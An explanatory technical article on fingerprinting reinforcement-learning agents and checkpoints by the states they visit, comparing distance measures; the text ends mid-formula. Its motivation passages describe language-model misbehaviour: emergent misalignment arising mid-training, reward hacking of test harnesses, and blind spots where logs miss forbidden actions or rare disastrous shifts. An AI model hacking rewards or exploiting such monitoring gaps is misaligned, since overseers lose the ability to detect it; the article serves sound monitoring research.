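# Fingerprinting AI agents by the states they visit, across many training checkpoints

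## Policies, checkpoints and the states an agent visits

Behavioural fingerprinting compares AI agents by what they do when they run, without examining their internal workings. An agent here is any program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a controller that balances a simulated pole, a game player, or a language model that edits files and runs commands. To fingerprint an agent, a researcher runs it, records the situations it gets into, and reduces the record to a fixed-length list of numbers. Agents that behave alike should get similar lists. The simplest list gives the share of time the agent spends in each situation, and many of the more elaborate methods start from it.

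The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of starting in each state, a transition rule T, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. At every step, the agent takes an action a in its current state s, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

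A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. In the basic case it is a table of probabilities π(a | s), the chance of taking action a in state s. These probabilities do not depend on the time step or on how the agent reached s, so textbooks call the policy stationary and Markovian. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the ordered record of states and actions. The return is the total reward along a trajectory. Often the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

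These terms fit a language-model agent imperfectly. The policy is the model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, context and feedback. An action is a message or a tool call. The state is harder to define. It could be the files on disk, the open web page, or the whole conversation so far, and the choice affects what a fingerprint can reveal.

### Why anyone would compare hundreds of checkpoints

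Training changes a policy through small updates, and engineers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, along the way. A training run is one training process from start to end. Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?*, treat a run as a sequence of policies leading from an initial one to a final one. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, kept 100 checkpoints per run, with three runs in each of five simple control environments.

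The usual way to compare checkpoints is to plot their returns. Returns are easy to collect and measure quality, but Kanervisto and colleagues point out that two policies can earn the same return while behaving quite differently. Comparing the policies' parameters, the numbers inside the network, doesn't help much either, because it is hard to tell whether a given change in them affects behaviour.

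A more pressing reason comes from language models, which can start behaving badly partway through a run even when their task score looks fine. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned large models to write insecure code, which sometimes causes emergent misalignment, or harmful behaviour well outside the narrow task. The study saved eight checkpoints over 40 training steps and tested each one. Misalignment appeared in seven combinations of model and random seed, and in those seven the last clean checkpoint had already learned, on average, 93% of the coding task. In five of them, stopping there would have kept at least 90% of the task performance. The timing varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last clean checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with another. A developer who looked only at the final checkpoint would not know that an earlier one was nearly as skilled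 and much better behaved.

Running a full set of behavioural tests on every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors 468 checkpoints through the models' internal activations instead. Statistics on the states an agent visits could be another alternative, at least where the agent is running anyway and the logs already exist.

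People mostly hope to catch misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its designers did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces misalignment to two sources, a flawed specification and a goal that generalises badly.

Reward hacking is a result of flawed specification, in which the policy scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but fails at what they wanted. For example, the designer of a traffic controller might reward average vehicle speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that optimising for speed in a traffic simulator broke this correlation and made commutes worse. When language-model agents hack rewards, they often exploit the evaluation machinery, such as the test harness, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term with that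 emphasis.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as competently pursuing an undesired goal that gives good performance in training situations and bad performance in new ones.

### The occupancy measure

The formal version of "share of time spent in each situation" is the occupancy measure. In its discounted form, for a process that goes on for ever, it is

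μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) is the probability that at step t the agent is in state s and takes action a. The factor (1 − γ) makes the entries add up to 1, because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ). Some definitions omit this factor, which changes only the scale. Summing μ(s, a) over the actions gives the state-visitation distribution d(s), which is the occupancy measure over states alone.

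*Model Imitation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers a natural interpretation of the discounting, in which the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. The occupancy measure is then the distribution of state-action pairs in an episode of that random length. With γ = 0.9, the average length is ten steps.

Many tasks have a fixed length, and for these Nkhumise and colleagues give a finite-horizon form in which all H steps of the episode count equally:

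μ(s, a) = (1/H) · Σₜ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with t = 1, …, H

Expected return follows directly from either form. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) times R(s, a). Weight this by γᵗ, add up over the steps, multiply by (1 − γ), and collect the terms that belong to the same pair. The probabilities for each pair add up to its occupancy, so

J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), over all pairs (s, a)

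where J is the expected return on the same normalised scale. In the finite-horizon case J is the average reward per step, and multiplying by H gives the expected total. Two policies with the same state-action occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under every reward function of this kind, including the "true" one that nobody managed to write down.

Laidlaw and colleagues use occupancy measures to define reward hacking precisely. Their definition first requires the written reward to correlate with the true reward over state-action pairs drawn from the occupancy measure of some ordinary base policy, because without that correlation the written reward was never a sensible stand-in for the true one. Hacking has occurred if optimising the written reward then produces a lower true return than the base policy had.

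### A fork and two rooms

An example environment has three states: a fork F and two rooms, A and B. An episode lasts ten steps. The agent spends the first step at the fork, where it picks a room, and the other nine in that room. Policy P picks A with probability 0.9, and policy Q with probability 0.1.

Under P the expected share of time in A is 0.9 × 9/10 = 0.81, and in B it is 0.1 × 9/10 = 0.09. Over (F, A, B) the state distributions are

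- P: (0.1, 0.81, 0.09)
- Q: (0.1, 0.09, 0.81)

If each step in room A earns a reward of 1, P collects 8.1 per episode on average and Q collects 0.9. If each step in either room earns 1, both collect 9, and the two policies look identical on a plot of returns even though their state distributions are as far apart as before.

The discounted form gives the same numbers if the agent stays in its room forever and γ is 0.9, because the fork gets 1 − γ = 0.1 and the rooms share the rest. With γ = 0.5, the distribution for P becomes (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), so half the fingerprint describes a single step at the fork. The discount factor therefore determines which part of an episode the fingerprint mostly measures. A low γ would almost hide a change that appears only late in long episodes.

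No single episode of P matches its average. In nine out of ten episodes, on average, the agent divides its time among the three states in the shares (0.1, 0.9, 0), and in the rest the shares are (0.1, 0, 0.9). *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) calls the shares in one episode the state visitation frequency and their expected value over many episodes the state distribution.

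P and Q also show why one might record states rather than actions. The two policies differ in one decision per episode and act identically for the other nine steps. Kanervisto and colleagues call such cases "doorway" scenarios: the policies look nearly the same when their actions are compared, although one of them almost never gets through the door. Comparing actions can also exaggerate differences. If two policies disagree wildly about what to do in states that neither can reach, a comparison over a fixed list that includes those states will still count the disagreement.

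### How much of a policy the occupancy measure fixes

With actions included, the occupancy measure holds nearly everything about a stationary policy. One divides:

π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σ μ(s, a′), with the sum over all actions a′

For P the entries at the fork are 0.09 for the door to A and 0.01 for the door to B, and 0.09/0.10 gives back the probability 0.9. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, rely on a theorem of Syed and colleagues from 2008 which says that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one stationary policy. "Valid" means that the flows balance. The time spent in a state has to equal what the starting distribution puts there plus what arrives from other states:

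Σ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ρ₀(s) + γ · Σ T(s | s′, a′) · μ(s′, a′)

The left side sums over the actions a, the right side sums over all earlier pairs (s′, a′), and ρ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s.

If the agent never visits s, the division gives zero over zero, which is undefined. The finite-horizon proof in *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) sets such states aside, since any action may be assigned there without affecting the result. Suppose the fork had a third door, to a room C, and P never took it. One version of P might behave harmlessly in C and another might cause damage there. Their occupancy measures would be identical, so no quantity of logs from ordinary episodes would distinguish them. Goal misgeneralisation often follows this pattern, with training never reaching the situations where the intended goal and the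 learned one lead to different behaviour.

In practice, the unvisited region is larger than the theory suggests. Ho and Ermon note that when an occupancy measure is estimated from a finite set of trajectories in a large environment, most of its entries are exactly zero because there is too little data.

### What goes missing without the actions

Fingerprints often use states alone, because nobody logged the actions or because the agents being compared have different sets of actions. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of how this can hide differences between agents. One agent goes round a circle clockwise and another goes round it anticlockwise. They visit every point equally often, so their state distributions are the same even though they never take the same action.

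Recording pairs of successive states distinguishes the two agents on the circle, because they have no transition in common. The state-transition occupancy measure μ(s, s′) gives the share of time in which the agent goes from s to s′. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) based the imitation method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* on this measure, partly because matching states alone can fail in cyclic tasks. They also note that different policies can share one transition occupancy.

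*Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proves exactly how much information is lost when two policies in the same environment are compared by their transitions alone, without their actions. It measures mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The mismatch between the two state-action occupancies equals the mismatch between the transition occupancies plus a term that compares the actions the two policies use to bring about the same transition. If only one action can produce each transition, that term is zero and dropping the actions loses no information. The term can be above zero for a robot hand with redundant joints, because many combinations of forces can move it from one pose to the next.

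Whether the extra term matters depends on the purpose. Torabi and colleagues ignored it because they wanted an imitator that has the same effect on the environment as the original. Someone looking for misconduct has less reason to ignore it, because a language-model agent may produce the same file by a permitted command or a forbidden one. If the state is only the contents of the disk, the two records are identical.

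### The order of events

An occupancy measure averages over time, so it discards the order in which an agent visits states. For example, suppose there is a door between rooms A and B, and two more agents. The first picks a room at random at the fork and stays there for all nine steps. The second also picks a room at random but switches rooms at every step, spending five steps in its first room and four in the other. Averaged over episodes, each agent spends 4.5 steps in A and 4.5 in B, so both have the state distribution (0.1, 0.45, 0.45). Keeping a separate distribution for each of the ten steps would not distinguish them, since at every step after the first both agents are in A with probability one half.

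The two agents differ clearly in any one episode. With a reward of 1 for each step in A, the first agent earns either 9 or 0 and the second earns either 5 or 4, although both have an expected return of 4.5. Adding actions or transitions to the fingerprint separates them, because one agent always stays in its current state and the other always moves.

When agents have memory, even recording their actions is not enough to tell them apart. Suppose a third agent tosses a coin at the start of each episode to decide whether to be a stayer or a switcher, and keeps to that decision throughout the episode. A fourth tosses a new coin at every step. Both pick their first room at random. Both agents spend 0.225 of the time on each of the four combinations of room and action (stay in A, leave A, stay in B, leave B), and their transitions also match. But the third agent produces only four sequences of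 rooms, two constant and two strictly alternating, while the fourth produces all 512 possible sequences with equal probability.

This is an instance of a general theorem. The third agent's policy is non-Markovian, meaning that its actions depend on its history as well as its present state. *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (Laroche and Tachet Des Combes, 2023) shows that for any such policy there is a memoryless one with the same state-action occupancy measure. Textbooks had long given this result for countable sets of states and actions, and the paper extends it to continuous ones. The result can fail when the occupancy is infinite, but discounting or a fixed episode length keeps it finite. Mutti and colleagues present the construction as the earlier division, done separately at each step. In state s at step t, the memoryless policy takes each action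 as often as the original policy does on average in that state at that step. The resulting policy may vary with t, but it needs no record of the past.

The uniqueness theorem that Ho and Ermon use applies only to stationary policies. An occupancy measure picks out one stationary policy, but any number of policies with memory may share it. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) lists ensembles of policies and policies updated online among the common examples of policies with memory. The second kind matters for checkpoints because logs gathered during training mix the behaviour of many successive policies, and the resulting occupancy measure might match that of a single policy that never existed in the run.

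Enlarging the state recovers the order of visits. Mutti and colleagues define an extended process in which each state is the entire history so far, so a policy with memory becomes an ordinary Markovian one. In the rooms example, this gives the third and fourth agents very different distributions. But the number of states grows quickly, and two rooms and nine steps already make 512 complete histories. For a language-model agent whose state is the full transcript, almost every state in the log would occur exactly once, and visit counts would be uninformative until someone decided which transcripts to treat as alike.

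## How to measure the distance between two policies

A behavioural distance measures how differently two policies behave. To define one, a researcher has to choose what to record about each policy and how to compare the two records. Kanervisto and colleagues ask only that the distance be non-negative and symmetric and, ideally, that it grow as the policies' behaviour diverges. Many formulas meet these conditions, and they can give different answers about which of two policies is closer to a third.

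### Returns, weights, actions or states

Returns are the easiest to compare, since the distance is a single subtraction, but they can't distinguish policies that achieve the same return in different ways.

Network weights have the opposite fault, because they can differ even when two policies are identical. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the policy. For this reason, *System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) measures how much the members of a robot team differ by comparing their policies' outputs instead of their weights.

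That leaves actions and states. An action-based distance puts both policies in the same states and compares what they would do there:

D(π, π′) = Σ w(s) · δ(π(· | s), π′(· | s)), over all states s

Here δ is a distance between two distributions over actions, and w(s) is the weight that the researcher gives to state s. To compute a state-based distance, the researcher runs both policies and compares their state-visitation distributions. An action-based distance leaves out the environment's transition rule unless the weights depend on it, so it can show that two policies choose different actions but not whether those actions have different effects.

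### Three ways for action comparison to mislead

Kanervisto and colleagues demonstrated the problem in five-by-five grid worlds. They took pairs of deterministic policies, ran each policy for 10,000 episodes, and calculated the share of steps it spent in each cell. Their state distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' shares. Their action distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, over all four directions in every non-wall cell.

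The first experiment made the environment noisier. With enough noise, both agents wander at random whichever moves they choose, so the state distance shrinks. The action distance doesn't change, because the two policies still choose different moves.

Another grid world had a doorway, and one policy reached the far side only when noise pushed it through. The action distance between the two policies was still small, since complete disagreement in one cell adds only 2 to a distance that can reach 50 in an open grid of this size.

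In the last world, the two policies behaved identically in every cell they could reach and differed only in cells they could not reach. The state distance correctly showed no difference, while the action distance was high.

Choosing the weights well fixes the last problem. Bettini and colleagues compare actions only on observations collected by running the agents. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Novel Policy Seeking with Constrained Optimization*, propose weighting each state by how often policies visit it on average. Neither approach helps with noise, and weighting by visits can make the doorway problem worse. P and Q act differently only at the fork, where they spend a tenth of their time. Half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities there is 0.8, so the weighted action distance is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The same half-sum for their state distributions is 0.72.

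### What action comparison does better

Comparing policies by their actions requires no new episodes, because you can compute each new checkpoint's action probabilities on any stored list of states. To compare the states they visit, you have to run every checkpoint in the environment, which may be slow or expensive.

Sun and colleagues add that an action distance is also useful for training. They wanted an algorithm to find policies unlike those it had already found, and an action distance gives it feedback at every step. Several earlier measures of novelty gave only one score for the whole episode, which made it hard to work out which steps had contributed to it.

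Kanervisto and colleagues compared the two kinds of distance inside a training algorithm. Trust-region methods limit how far each update may change a policy, because one bad update can ruin it. The test environment was a five-dimensional grid with five moves in each cell. One move took the agent forward and earned a reward of 1, two returned it to the start, and two did nothing. Episodes ended after 25 steps. They trained the agent with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, but removed its usual limit on updates. After every update, the program measured the distance between the old and new policies, and it stopped updating on the current data once that distance passed a threshold.

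The action constraint reused the states already collected and measured distance as the largest change in action probabilities at any one of them. The two state constraints required gathering five episodes of data for each comparison. One fitted a single Gaussian to the visited states, and the other used policy supervectors, which summarise the states with a mixture of Gaussians.

After 50 repetitions, Kanervisto and colleagues judged the action constraint best suited to the task, although the Gaussian state constraint slowly reached the highest score of the three. Scores with the supervector constraint rose quickly and then fell. All three constraints did better than no constraint, but standard PPO did better still, partly because it made 640 small updates per round while the others made at most 100.

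State comparison did not win easily, even though the grid was deliberately full of doorways, which might have been expected to favour it. The action constraint probably benefited from using the largest change in any state, because an average can hide a big change in one critical cell. Kanervisto and colleagues conclude that state-based distances are not yet practical inside the training loop, but recommend them for analysing policies from outside it and for encouraging novelty.

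### Six distances between distributions

Researchers have several standard ways to compare the state distributions of two policies. Let p and q be the state distributions of P and Q from the fork example. Over (F, A, B), p is (0.1, 0.81, 0.09) and q is (0.1, 0.09, 0.81).

**Total variation** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(s) − q(s)| = ½ (0 + 0.72 + 0.72) = 0.72

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1. Suppose someone picks policy P or Q by a fair coin toss, draws one state from that policy's state distribution, and asks which policy the state came from. The best possible guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, which is 86% here.

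**The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · ln(p(s)/q(s)) = 0.81 · ln 9 − 0.09 · ln 9 ≈ 1.58 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The number is the average evidence that one state drawn from P provides that it came from P and not Q.

**The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence** compares each distribution with their average, m = (p + q)/2, which here is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45):

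JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ≈ 0.48 bits

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between 0 and 1 bit. In the guessing game, it is the average amount of information that one state gives about the coin toss.

**The chi-squared divergence** squares the differences and divides by the second distribution:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p(s) − q(s))²/q(s) = 0.5184/0.09 + 0.5184/0.81 = 6.4

Room A contributes 5.76 of the total because P visits it often and Q rarely does. This sensitivity to states that the second policy rarely visits is useful in theory, and Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem on reward hacking relies on it.

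**The Wasserstein distance**, or earth mover's distance, treats p as a pile of sand and asks how much work it takes to reshape it into q. A transport plan says how much mass to move from each state to each other state, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W₁(p, q) = minimum over plans of Σ plan(s, s′) · c(s, s′)

The ground distance c(s, s′) is how far one unit of mass travels when it moves from s to s′. If A and B lie two steps apart, with the fork between them, the plan has to move 0.72 of the mass two steps, so the distance between the policies is 0.72 × 2 = 1.44.

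**The maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) maps every state to a list of features, averages the features over each distribution, and takes the distance between the averages. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, use it to compare occupancy measures over state-action pairs. In practice one needs only a kernel k(s, s′), a function that says how similar two states are:

MMD²(p, q) = Σ (p(s) − q(s)) · (p(s′) − q(s′)) · k(s, s′), over all pairs of states

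A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−c²/(2σ²)), where c is the distance between the two states and the bandwidth σ sets how close they must be to count as similar. With this kernel, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. MMD between P and Q is about 0.95 when the three states lie on a line and σ equals one step.

These numbers are on different scales, so 6.4 and 0.72 can't be compared directly. The following table adds a more extreme pair, in which one policy always picks room A and the other always picks room B.

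| Distance | P and Q | Always A and always B | Depends on a distance between states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.72 | 0.9 | No |
| KL divergence | 1.58 nats | Infinite | No |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.48 bits | 0.9 bits | No |
| Chi-squared | 6.4 | Infinite | No |
| Wasserstein | 1.44 | 1.8 | Yes |
| MMD, σ = 1 step | 0.95 | 1.18 | Yes, through the kernel |

### When one policy visits states that the other never does

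The infinite entries come from dividing by zero, which happens in KL(p‖q) and χ²(p‖q) whenever P spends any time in a state that Q never visits. The order of the two policies matters in general, though not for P and Q, because they are mirror images. Suppose a new checkpoint behaves like P 99% of the time and spends the other 1% in a third room, C, where P never goes. The KL divergence is infinite with the new checkpoint as the first argument, but only about 0.01 nats with P first, which looks like almost no change.

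Neither answer is very useful for measuring how much a policy has changed. A common fix is to add a small count to every state, but the result then depends heavily on the size of that count. Kanervisto and colleagues used total variation for their histograms of visited states because so many entries were zero. For the checkpoint that visits C, total variation is 0.01 in either order.

Continuous states and actions cause a related problem. Bettini and colleagues consider two Gaussian distributions of equal width whose means stay fixed while the width shrinks. The KL divergence is (difference in means)²/(2 × width²). With means one unit apart, it is 50 nats at a width of 0.1 and 5,000 nats at a width of 0.01, while the Wasserstein distance remains 1. Policies often become more certain as they train, so a growing KL divergence between their actions may reflect only that certainty. Computing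 KL divergence directly in continuous spaces is also often intractable, according to *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* (2026).

Bettini and colleagues also want a distance to obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one policy to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The distances from checkpoint 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 then give an upper limit on the distance from 1 to 3. Total variation, the Wasserstein distance, MMD and the square root of the JS divergence all satisfy the inequality, but KL and chi-squared do not.

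### Choosing a ground distance

Total variation and JS stay finite, but they reach their maximum once two policies have no states in common. A robot that works one centimetre from the usual place and one that works far away would both be at the maximum distance from the original. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this hurts imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. Early on, the learner often visits states that the expert never visited, and a measure already at its maximum gives it almost no indication of how to get closer to the expert. The Wasserstein distance still provides guidance because it accounts for how far away the expert's states are.

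*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with policies that cross a grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. The first two policies keep close to the upper edge, and a third takes a very different route. Between the start and the goal, the first policy shares no cells with the second or the third. Comparing visit frequencies therefore puts the second and third at the same distance from the first, although a person looking at the paths would say the first two are more alike.

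To use the Wasserstein distance, someone has to choose a ground distance, which defines how far apart any two states are. If rooms A and B were 20 steps apart, the Wasserstein distance between P and Q would be 14.4, but the first four distances in the table would not change. Zhu and colleagues suggest kinematic distance for a robot arm, path length for navigation, and distance between learned features for images, and they warn that a badly chosen ground distance can make a method fail. No ground distance is obvious for a language-model agent whose states are folders of files or long transcripts.

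MMD has the same difficulty, and it also requires choosing a bandwidth, σ. At σ = 10 steps, the two rooms count as nearly the same place, and the MMD between P and Q drops from 0.95 to about 0.14. At a very small σ, all distinct states count as equally different, so the distance between the rooms stops mattering. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis list the choice of bandwidth among the limitations of AutoQD, a system that searches for policies that are both good and varied. In their experiments on a simulated two-legged walker, AutoQD seems to have given too much weight to the foot joints, and it missed variations such as lifting the legs fully. A search that used hand-made descriptions of behaviour found a more varied set of policies there.

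### Estimating the distance from samples

In practice, p and q are unknown, and we have only the states that each policy visited. Counting visits is enough to estimate p and q when there are a few discrete states, but it fails in larger environments. For example, dividing each of the 24 dimensions of a simulated walker's state into ten bins gives 10²⁴ cells, nearly all of them empty.

One solution is to train a discriminator, a classifier that estimates which policy a state came from. Kanervisto and colleagues train one neural network per policy to distinguish its states from those of all the other policies combined. This takes 100 networks for 100 checkpoints, whereas training one for every pair would take 4,950.

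If both sides have equal weight in training, the best possible discriminator for P against Q outputs

D(s) = p(s)/(p(s) + q(s))

and rearranging this gives the density ratio,

p(s)/q(s) = D(s)/(1 − D(s))

For the fork example, D is 0.9 in room A, 0.1 in room B and 0.5 at the fork, so the ratios are 9, 1/9 and 1. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over states from P gives the KL divergence of 1.58 nats. The researcher doesn't have to estimate p or q separately, which is hard in a large space. The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the total variation. By the guessing game above, an accuracy of 86% on new, balanced data means that the total variation is at least 0.72.

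Kanervisto and colleagues turn the ratios into a distance by averaging q(s)/p(s) over states from Q and p(s)/q(s) over states from P, then adding the two averages. When only these two policies are compared, each average is 7.4 and the total is 14.8. Each average equals 1 plus a chi-squared divergence, so the total is 2 for identical policies, and the measure is as sensitive to rarely visited states as chi-squared is. This sensitivity may partly explain why the measure needed many episodes per policy before its results became stable.

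If the two policies have no states in common, a perfect discriminator outputs exactly 0 or 1 and the ratio becomes infinite again. Kanervisto and colleagues limit the network's raw output to between −10 and 10, which caps the ratio at about 22,000. A distance near the maximum this cap allows shows that the network can easily separate the two policies, but not how far apart they are.

The Wasserstein distance can be computed directly from sampled points, so it doesn't need density ratios. In one dimension, with equally many samples from each policy, it is the average gap between matching entries in the two sorted lists. In many dimensions, it requires a lot of computation. *Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling* (Jiang, Yu and Lu, 2021) addresses this by projecting the points onto random lines, calculating the one-dimensional distance on each line, and averaging the results.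 The paper applies this method to the actions of opponents in multi-agent games.

All these estimates have sampling noise, so two batches of episodes from the same unchanged policy will usually come out some distance apart.

### What the Wasserstein distance says about returns

A small Wasserstein distance between two occupancy measures guarantees that the policies earn similar returns, provided that the reward changes gradually from one situation to the next. The formal condition is that the reward is Lipschitz. There must be a constant L such that, for any two state-action pairs,

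|R(s, a) − R(s′, a′)| ≤ L · c((s, a), (s′, a′))

where c is the ground distance between the pairs. Nkhumise and colleagues take c to be the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. With J as the expected return on the normalised scale, the bound is

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ L · W₁(μ, μ′)

For the ordinary discounted return, the right side has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ). Nkhumise and colleagues credit the result to Pirotta and colleagues (2015).

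The bound holds because a transport plan changes one occupancy measure into the other by moving mass between state-action pairs. Moving one unit of mass over a distance c changes the expected reward by at most L · c. Over the optimal plan, these changes add up to at most L · W₁.

Suppose the reward per step is 1 in room A, ½ at the fork and 0 in room B. Each unit of distance changes the reward by ½, so L = ½. The reward depends only on the state, so the state distributions are enough to compute the bound, which is ½ × 1.44 = 0.72. The average reward per step is 0.86 for P and 0.14 for Q, so the actual difference is also 0.72.

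The bound is only an upper limit on the difference in return. If both rooms give the same reward, P and Q have the same return despite being 1.44 apart, so a large distance is not evidence that a policy has become worse.

The Lipschitz condition is the weak point for detecting misbehaviour, because harmful outcomes often lie right next to harmless ones. Suppose a policy shifts 1% of its time from a safe state with a reward of 0 to a disastrous state one step away, where the reward is −100. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but the average reward falls by 1. The bound still holds because L is at least 100 in this environment, but someone who saw only the distance would probably not be alarmed.

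Total variation gives a similar guarantee without requiring a ground distance or a smooth reward. The difference in J is at most the total variation between the occupancy measures times the gap between the highest and lowest reward. In the disaster example, this bound is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which equals the actual loss.

### What happened when researchers switched from actions to states

Most of the experimental evidence comes from work on policy diversity, which aims to train several policies that solve the same task in different ways. The algorithm needs a distance to determine when a new policy is different enough, and a bad distance produces policies that look alike.

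In the grid of Fu and colleagues, two policies run close to the diagonal and a third follows the edge. An action-based earth mover's distance was ½ between the two diagonal policies and ⅛ between a diagonal policy and the edge policy, so it wrongly placed the two diagonal policies farther apart. An earth mover's distance between the visited states gave the right order, with 5.7 for the diagonal pair and 11.3 for the other pair. Action-based KL was infinite for both pairs.

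A more practical example comes from Google Research Football, a simulated football game. A player standing idle far from the attack can output random actions without affecting play. These actions still produce a large action-based distance, so an algorithm can satisfy its diversity requirement by changing only what the idle player does.

Fu and colleagues then trained four football policies one after another, requiring each to keep a minimum distance from the earlier ones. In the cleanest comparison, they changed only the distance, from a Wasserstein distance on states to a cross-entropy measure on actions, and counted how many of the four policies passed the ball along different routes. The average was 3.0 with the state distance in all three scenarios. With the action measure, it fell to 2.7 with three attackers against one defender, 2.3 in a counter-attack and 1.7 at a corner kick. Training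 four policies from different random seeds with no diversity requirement gave 2.0 at the corner kick, so the action measure did not help there. These averages come from only three repetitions, and the differences in the first two scenarios are small compared with the variation between repetitions.

Action comparison held up better in other environments. On a simulated humanoid, an existing action-based method called RSPO reached a diversity score of 0.53, the same as a kernel-based state distance, while the Wasserstein version reached 0.71 with a wide spread. On a hard map in the strategy game StarCraft, RSPO scored 0.070, against 0.072 for the kernel and 0.056 for Wasserstein. Fu and colleagues point out that the humanoid's actions are closely tied to its states, and that on the StarCraft maps every agent takes part in the attack. So state distance seems to help most where many actions have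 no effect or the same effect. This may well apply to a language-model agent, which can phrase the same command in many ways.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis also report that AutoQD, which uses MMD between occupancy measures, found better and more varied collections of policies than an action-based method in all six of their control tasks. But the two systems also search for policies very differently, so the improvement can't be attributed to the distance alone.

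### Comparing distributions of whole episodes

In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, Pacchiano, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2019) propose a framework that covers both actions and states. The researcher chooses a behavioural embedding map, a function that summarises a trajectory as a point. The point might be the final state, the total reward, the full list of actions, or the number of visits to each state. Running a policy many times produces a distribution of points, and the distance between two policies is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions.

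They prefer Wasserstein distance to KL divergence because it takes into account how different two points are, using whatever measure of difference the researcher chooses. KL also requires the probability of each point, which is hard to calculate when many unknown trajectories lead to the same point.

The method also produces a function that scores trajectories, with higher scores for behaviour that is common under one policy and rare under the other. Pacchiano and colleagues suggest that such scores could help detect anomalies, but they did not test this.

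In experiments by Pacchiano and colleagues, a Wasserstein limit on updates beat a standard KL limit on all six control tasks. Both limits compared actions, so the result supports using Wasserstein over KL but doesn't help in choosing between actions and states. In a second set of experiments, a wall stood between the agent and its goal, and heading straight for the goal led to a dead end. The researchers rewarded policies for differing from earlier ones, comparing them by final state for a moving point and by accumulated rewards for a four-legged robot. Of the methods tested, only theirs got both agents to the goal.

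Because the framework compares whole episodes, it can detect differences that a state distribution averages away. In the earlier example, one agent stays in its first room and the other switches rooms at every step, yet every state-based distance in the table is zero. If the map counts visits per episode, the first agent visits one room nine times and never visits the other, while the second visits one room five times and the other four times. Adding the absolute differences in visits gives a Wasserstein distance of 8.

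Kanervisto and colleagues object that it is unclear how the choice of map affects the results. The choice can matter a lot, even for the same two agents. Suppose room A gives a reward of 1 per step. If the map records only total reward, the first agent gets 9 or 0 and the second gets 5 or 4, so the distance is 4. If the map records only the final room, both agents end in A half the time and B half the time, so the distance is zero.

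## Policy supervectors: a speaker-recognition method applied to agents

For large environments, Kanervisto and colleagues propose a summary method borrowed from speech technology that takes less computation than histograms or discriminators. They divide the visited states into a few dozen regions shared by all the policies and record the average position of a given policy's states in each region. The resulting list of numbers is the policy supervector.

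### How speech researchers compare voices

Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. *Speaker Verification Using Adapted Gaussian Mixture Models* (Reynolds, Quatieri and Dunn, 2000) describes a system that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built for this task. The system takes a 20-millisecond slice of speech every 10 milliseconds and turns each slice into a list of numbers that describes its spectrum. It treats each list as a point and the recording as a cloud of these points, ignoring their order.

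A Gaussian mixture model describes the shape of such a cloud as a weighted sum of K bell curves, called components:

g(s) = Σ wₖ · N(s; mₖ, vₖ), over the components k = 1, …, K

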